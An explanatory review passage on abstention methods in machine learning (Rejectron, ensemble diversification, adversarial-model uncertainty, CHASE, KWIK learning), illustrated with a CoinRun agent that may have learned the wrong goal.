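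Some of these abstentions are needless in hindsight. If h had been "get the coin", the agent would have abstained on the same 300 levels, even though every move it withheld was correct. Label noise can force further errors or abstentions. If the designer knows only that some hypothesis errs on at most a share η of inputs, both in training and in use, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate in use and the abstention rate on training-like inputs both stay below √(η/8). With 2% of labels wrong, this bound is 5%.

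The unlabelled inputs are essential. Any classifier that makes at least one mistake is vulnerable to an opponent who finds that mistake and repeats it. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this by taking a misclassified example of each of eight handwritten lower-case letters and making 3,000 nearly identical copies of each example. SelectiveNet, a network that learns to abstain without seeing the inputs it will be used on, had an error rate of 77% on this test, compared with 0.8% on a test where half the letters were capitals.

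They tested a simplified version of their method, which trained a classifier to tell the training inputs from the new ones and rejected whatever looked new. It kept both errors and needless rejections low on the two tests. The experiment therefore supports using unlabelled inputs from deployment, but it provides little evidence about the search for rival hypotheses.

### Novel inputs and disputed inputs

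Hypotheses that fit the training data can agree about an input far from that data and disagree about one close to it, as the four training points from the earlier linear example show. The negative examples were at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and the positive ones at (4, 0) and (4, 2). The point (20, 1) is about 16 units from the nearest of them, yet every line that fits the data labels it positive. The point (4, 2.5) is only half a unit from a positive example, but some sloping lines that fit the data pass between the two and label it negative, while other lines that fit label it positive.

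A novelty detector, which abstains on inputs far from the training data, would abstain on the first point and answer the second, while a learner that abstains on disagreement would do the reverse. The same difference occurs in the running example.

| Input | Looks unlike training? | Do the goals conflict? | Novelty detector | Abstaining on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar level | no | no | answers | answers |
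| New background colour | yes | no | abstains | answers |
| Displaced coin, usual scenery | barely | yes | probably answers | abstains |
| Displaced coin, new background colour | yes | yes | abstains | abstains |

Goldwasser and colleagues also designed an unsupervised version of Rejectron, which ignores the training labels. It searches for two hypotheses that agree with each other on the training inputs but differ on many new ones. It would abstain on a cluster of new inputs around (20, 1), because one line can put all the points on the same side while another separates the cluster from the rest. This version works with any classifier and any number of classes, but it also abstains on inputs that are merely novel.

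Surveys of abstention tend to have no category for the third row of the table. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, divide rejection into ambiguity and novelty, as Hendrickx and colleagues do, but tie ambiguity to closeness to the decision boundary. They present novelty rejection as the remedy for having too little data to determine the model, and mention a medical system that declines to predict for patients younger than those it learned from. A displaced coin in the usual scenery triggers neither kind of rejection, because the agent is confident and the picture is almost the same as in training.

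Novelty detection has the advantage of working even when the hypothesis class doesn't contain the true rule. If a new background breaks the agent's vision in a way that no hypothesis in the class describes, the hypotheses may all agree and all be wrong, in which case only the novelty detector will abstain. A designer who can tolerate the extra refusals has good reason to use novelty detection alongside hypothesis disagreement.

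### Training networks to disagree

Rejectron assumes an algorithm that finds the best hypothesis in a class, and neural networks have no such algorithm. The main neural versions, which date from 2022 to 2024, train several models, or one network with several output layers (heads), to agree on the training data and differ on unlabelled inputs. Because of their age, their scores don't measure how current networks perform.

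Ordinary ensembles are bad at detecting disagreement on inputs unlike the training data, because separately trained networks tend to pick the same simple feature and so make the same mistakes. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training photographs that always show cows on grass and camels on sand. One output head of a network could learn the animal and another the background, and the two would then disagree on a photograph of a cow in the desert.

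Lee and colleagues train the heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled inputs, so that one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Rewarding the heads only for disagreeing wouldn't be enough, because a second head could copy the first on the training data and give the opposite answer on every unlabelled input without learning anything new about cows. An optional loss term keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected one. After training, people label the few inputs on which the heads differ most, and the designer keeps the head that does best on them.

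The test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, after removing every training example whose background didn't match the bird. On the combination of bird and background where accuracy was lowest, the method reached 82.4% and an ensemble of two ordinary networks reached 34.8%. Choosing between those two networks with the same labelling step raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so the improvement came from training the heads to differ.

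The independence rule can fail in the running example. If "right" is the correct move on nearly every training level, two heads that always answer "right" fit the training data. They are also independent, since one head's constant answer carries no information about the other's, and their mix of answers matches the training mix. To rule out these heads, the designer would have to include some moves to the left in the mix of answers the method uses as its target.

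Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after another. The first learns normally. The second learns the same labels, but also incurs a penalty on each unlabelled input equal to

−ln(probability that the two models would give different answers).

If both models give "right" a probability of 0.98, they would differ only 4% of the time, and the penalty is 3.2. If the second model gives "left" a probability of 0.98, the penalty falls to 0.04. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this penalty works in a simple case where colour and shape predict the label equally well. If the first model uses colour, the second will use shape, provided the unlabelled inputs contain the combinations of colour and shape missing from training.

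In one test, each handwritten digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in testing. An ordinary network got 12.3% right, little better than the 10% expected from guessing, while the better model of a disagreeing pair got 90.2%. The better model still got 90.1% when training and testing used only the digits 0 to 4 and the unlabelled inputs showed 5 to 9. The gain was much smaller on a harder task that paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks. The better model scored 73.3% when the unlabelled inputs came from the test distribution and 58.0% when they showed other objects, compared with 50% for guessing.

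In another experiment, the researchers trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of small photographs, used five other classes as the unlabelled inputs, and tested the ensembles on photographs from a third source. On these, ordinary ensembles often assigned an answer a probability above 0.9. The disagreeing ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7, and their accuracy on familiar photographs fell only from 92% to 91.2%. Abstaining when average confidence is below a threshold would therefore catch many more of the unfamiliar photographs with the disagreeing ensembles.

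Both methods require unlabelled inputs on which the features predict different labels. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by having the models disagree on difficult training examples. Each example's weight grows with the ensemble's error on it. To save computation, the method compares only one random pair of models at a time and trains only the last two layers. This made it practical for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

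Researchers counted how many different answers five models gave to the same photograph. For the version of the diversified models that best detected new kinds of object, the average was 1.36 on ordinary photographs and 4.68 on photographs of plants and animals from outside the 1,000 classes. A normal ensemble averaged close to 1 on ordinary photographs and only 1.23 on another set of new objects, where the diversified models averaged 4.11. But this method can't reveal a displaced coin in a game if the coin is never displaced in training, unless the models' disagreement about difficult familiar levels happens to extend to that case.

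### Searching for a rival at one input

In *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) search for a separate adversarial model at each new input. This model is nearly as probable as the original given the training data, but its prediction at the new input differs by at least a set amount. The disbelief index for support vector machines uses the same idea. It measures how much worse a classifier fits the training data when it has to give the new input the opposite label.

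The search starts from a copy of the trained network and adjusts its weights to push the prediction towards a chosen class. A penalty grows when the training error exceeds the original's by more than a small margin. The method runs one search for each class, because repeated searches without a target tended to end at the same answer. It then averages how far the models found along the way differ from the original, giving more weight to those that fit the training data better. This gives a graded score, so a single poorly fitting model doesn't force an abstention.

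The table gives their main ImageNet results. Each number is the probability that the score ranks an input of the stated kind as more uncertain than an ordinary or correctly classified one, so 0.5 is chance.

| What the score should detect | The network's own entropy | Ensemble of different-sized networks | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects that classifiers confidently mislabel | 0.626 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
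| Known objects that classifiers confidently mislabel | 0.792 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| The network's mistakes on ordinary photographs | 0.867 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

Schweighofer and colleagues adjusted only the network's last layer in these tests. An ensemble that also varied only the last layer, but did not search for disagreement, scored 0.562 on the new objects. Both methods could use the same features, so the search seems to account for most of the difference.

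The search has to run again for every input, which is slow for an agent that must choose a move many times a second. But running all 1,000 searches for every photograph in the two sets of confidently mislabelled objects took less computation than training one more network for the ensemble.

*CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, which compares explanations that the designer names in advance. The paper studies videos of pairs of tiny membrane sacs that may be joined by a thread too fine to see reliably. One part of the network predicts the next frame as if the sacs were joined, and another predicts it as if they were separate. The system abstains when both parts predict about equally well.

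On simulated videos with 80% coverage, this method had almost the same selective risk as an ensemble (3.80% against 3.82%), but the share of its abstentions that were on truly ambiguous videos was 4 percentage points higher. When Jhawar and colleagues also trained the abstention rule on labels marking which videos were ambiguous, the advantage over an ensemble trained on the same labels was 28 points, and the risk was again nearly the same. Comparing selective risk alone would not have revealed this difference. In a trial on 11 real cases, the system answered 8 without error and abstained on the only separated pair. This is encouraging, but 11 cases are far too few to establish reliability.

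CHASE, short for "Competing Hypotheses for Ambiguity-Aware Selective Prediction", mostly deals with the kind of uncertainty found at the fork, despite its name. Someone who knew exactly how joined and separate sacs behave could still be unable to tell from the video which pair they were watching. The method doesn't look for a second rule that fits the training set.

### When a network can fit any answer

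The main objection to all these methods is that large networks are too flexible. A large network can usually learn one additional picture with any label and still fit the rest of the training data. So for nearly every new input and every possible answer, some setting of the weights fits the training data and gives that answer. A learner that abstains unless all such settings agree would abstain on nearly every new input, even a familiar level with one cloud moved.

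Rejectron's guarantee fails for the same reason. If a network can fit any labels on n inputs, its VC dimension is at least n, and the limit on errors and abstentions rises above 100%. Rubinstein and colleagues' ImageNet models show the problem in practice. In the version that best detected corrupted photographs, the five models gave five different answers to essentially every photograph, including the ordinary ones. Their graded score was still slightly higher for corrupted photographs (4.16 for mild corruption) than for ordinary ones (3.98), but a rule requiring unanimity would have abstained on essentially all of them.

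Any reply has to exclude some hypotheses that fit the training data, so it depends on an assumption about the intended goal that the training data can't test.

The designer can restrict the class, for example by letting rivals differ from the original only in the last layer, so that a rival must reuse features the network already has. This assumes those features are enough to express the intended goal. Schweighofer and colleagues cite evidence that ImageNet classifiers usually learn the right features even when they rely on misleading ones. The CoinRun agent may be different. If its late features contain no trace of the coin, no change to the last layer can produce "get the coin". The search would then find no rival, so the designer would wrongly conclude that the move was safe. A restriction can also be too loose, since the five models that never agreed differed only in their last two layers.

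Giving more weight to simpler hypotheses excludes rivals such as "go to the right-hand end, except in this exact picture". Pagliardini and colleagues hope to find the intended rule among the few simplest that fit the training data, though it may not be the simplest. That seems reasonable for "get the coin", but less so for a goal with many exceptions, which are common in human instructions.

Whether the learner abstains also depends on how it uses the hypotheses' weights. Suppose each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight. A rival that needs 20 extra bits to describe one picture gets about a millionth of the original's weight, so the learner can safely ignore it. But if "get the coin" takes 3 bits more than "go to the right-hand end", it gets one ninth of their combined weight. The expected regret of going right when the coin has been moved is then about 0.11, so a learner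 with an abstention penalty of 0.2 goes right. A learner that acts only when the ten simplest hypotheses agree would abstain if "get the coin" was among them.

Rejectron and the two methods from 2022 search for rivals that differ on many inputs. A rival that differs on only one picture in 1,000 falls below an ε of 1%, so Rejectron ignores it. Using these methods means assuming either that, if the agent has missed the intended goal, its answers would differ from the intended ones on a sizeable share of the inputs in use, or that rarer errors are tolerable.

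This requirement can't replace a restriction on the class, because a flexible network that can tell the batch from the training data can reverse its answers on the whole batch. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when distinguishing the batch from the training data is easier than learning a new feature. If all the displaced coins came with a purple sky, the second model could learn "go left under a purple sky" and never represent the coin. It would disagree correctly on that batch, but it would also disagree needlessly on every ordinary level with a purple sky and fail to disagree when a displaced coin appeared under a blue sky.

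### When one mistake is too many

An error rate of 1% allows 100 wrong answers in 10,000, and those could fall on any of the inputs. In *Reliable prediction* (2016), Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicat, argues that the usual guarantees of learning theory are too weak when one wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe and the inputs in use don't always resemble the training data. Her example is a powerful but not especially reliable system that predicts how a person would answer yes-or-no questions. The system should give its prediction when that is reliable, and otherwise ask the person and learn from the answer.

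KWIK learning, which forbids mistakes and limits the number of "I don't know" answers, has been proposed as a model for systems that predict a person's answer and ask the person when unsure. Suppose 100 experts each give a probability for the person's answer, and at least one expert is good. If the predictions of all the experts with a good record so far are within ε of each other, the system reports one of those predictions. Otherwise, it asks the person and scores the experts on the reply. Over time, bad experts lose their good records, so the system asks less often.

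Taylor contrasts KWIK learning, where the system asks only about inputs it actually receives, with active learning, where the system picks whichever questions would teach it most. An active learner may therefore ask strange questions that would never come up in practice.

She cautions that researchers have found it hard to prove that KWIK learning works for anything richer than a small, finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. A small change to the earlier faulty-machine example breaks the guarantee. If the threshold is a whole number of degrees, the gap between the hottest normal machine and the coolest faulty one eventually closes. If the threshold can be any real number, there is always another temperature inside the gap, and a sequence of inputs that keep falling there can make the learner say "I don't know" forever.

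Goldwasser and colleagues note that intervals on a line are also impossible to learn under these rules. Rejectron can handle intervals because it processes the new inputs as a batch and allows a small share of errors. A designer who can't accept any errors loses that advantage, and the guarantees available without it so far cover only hypothesis classes much simpler than a neural network.
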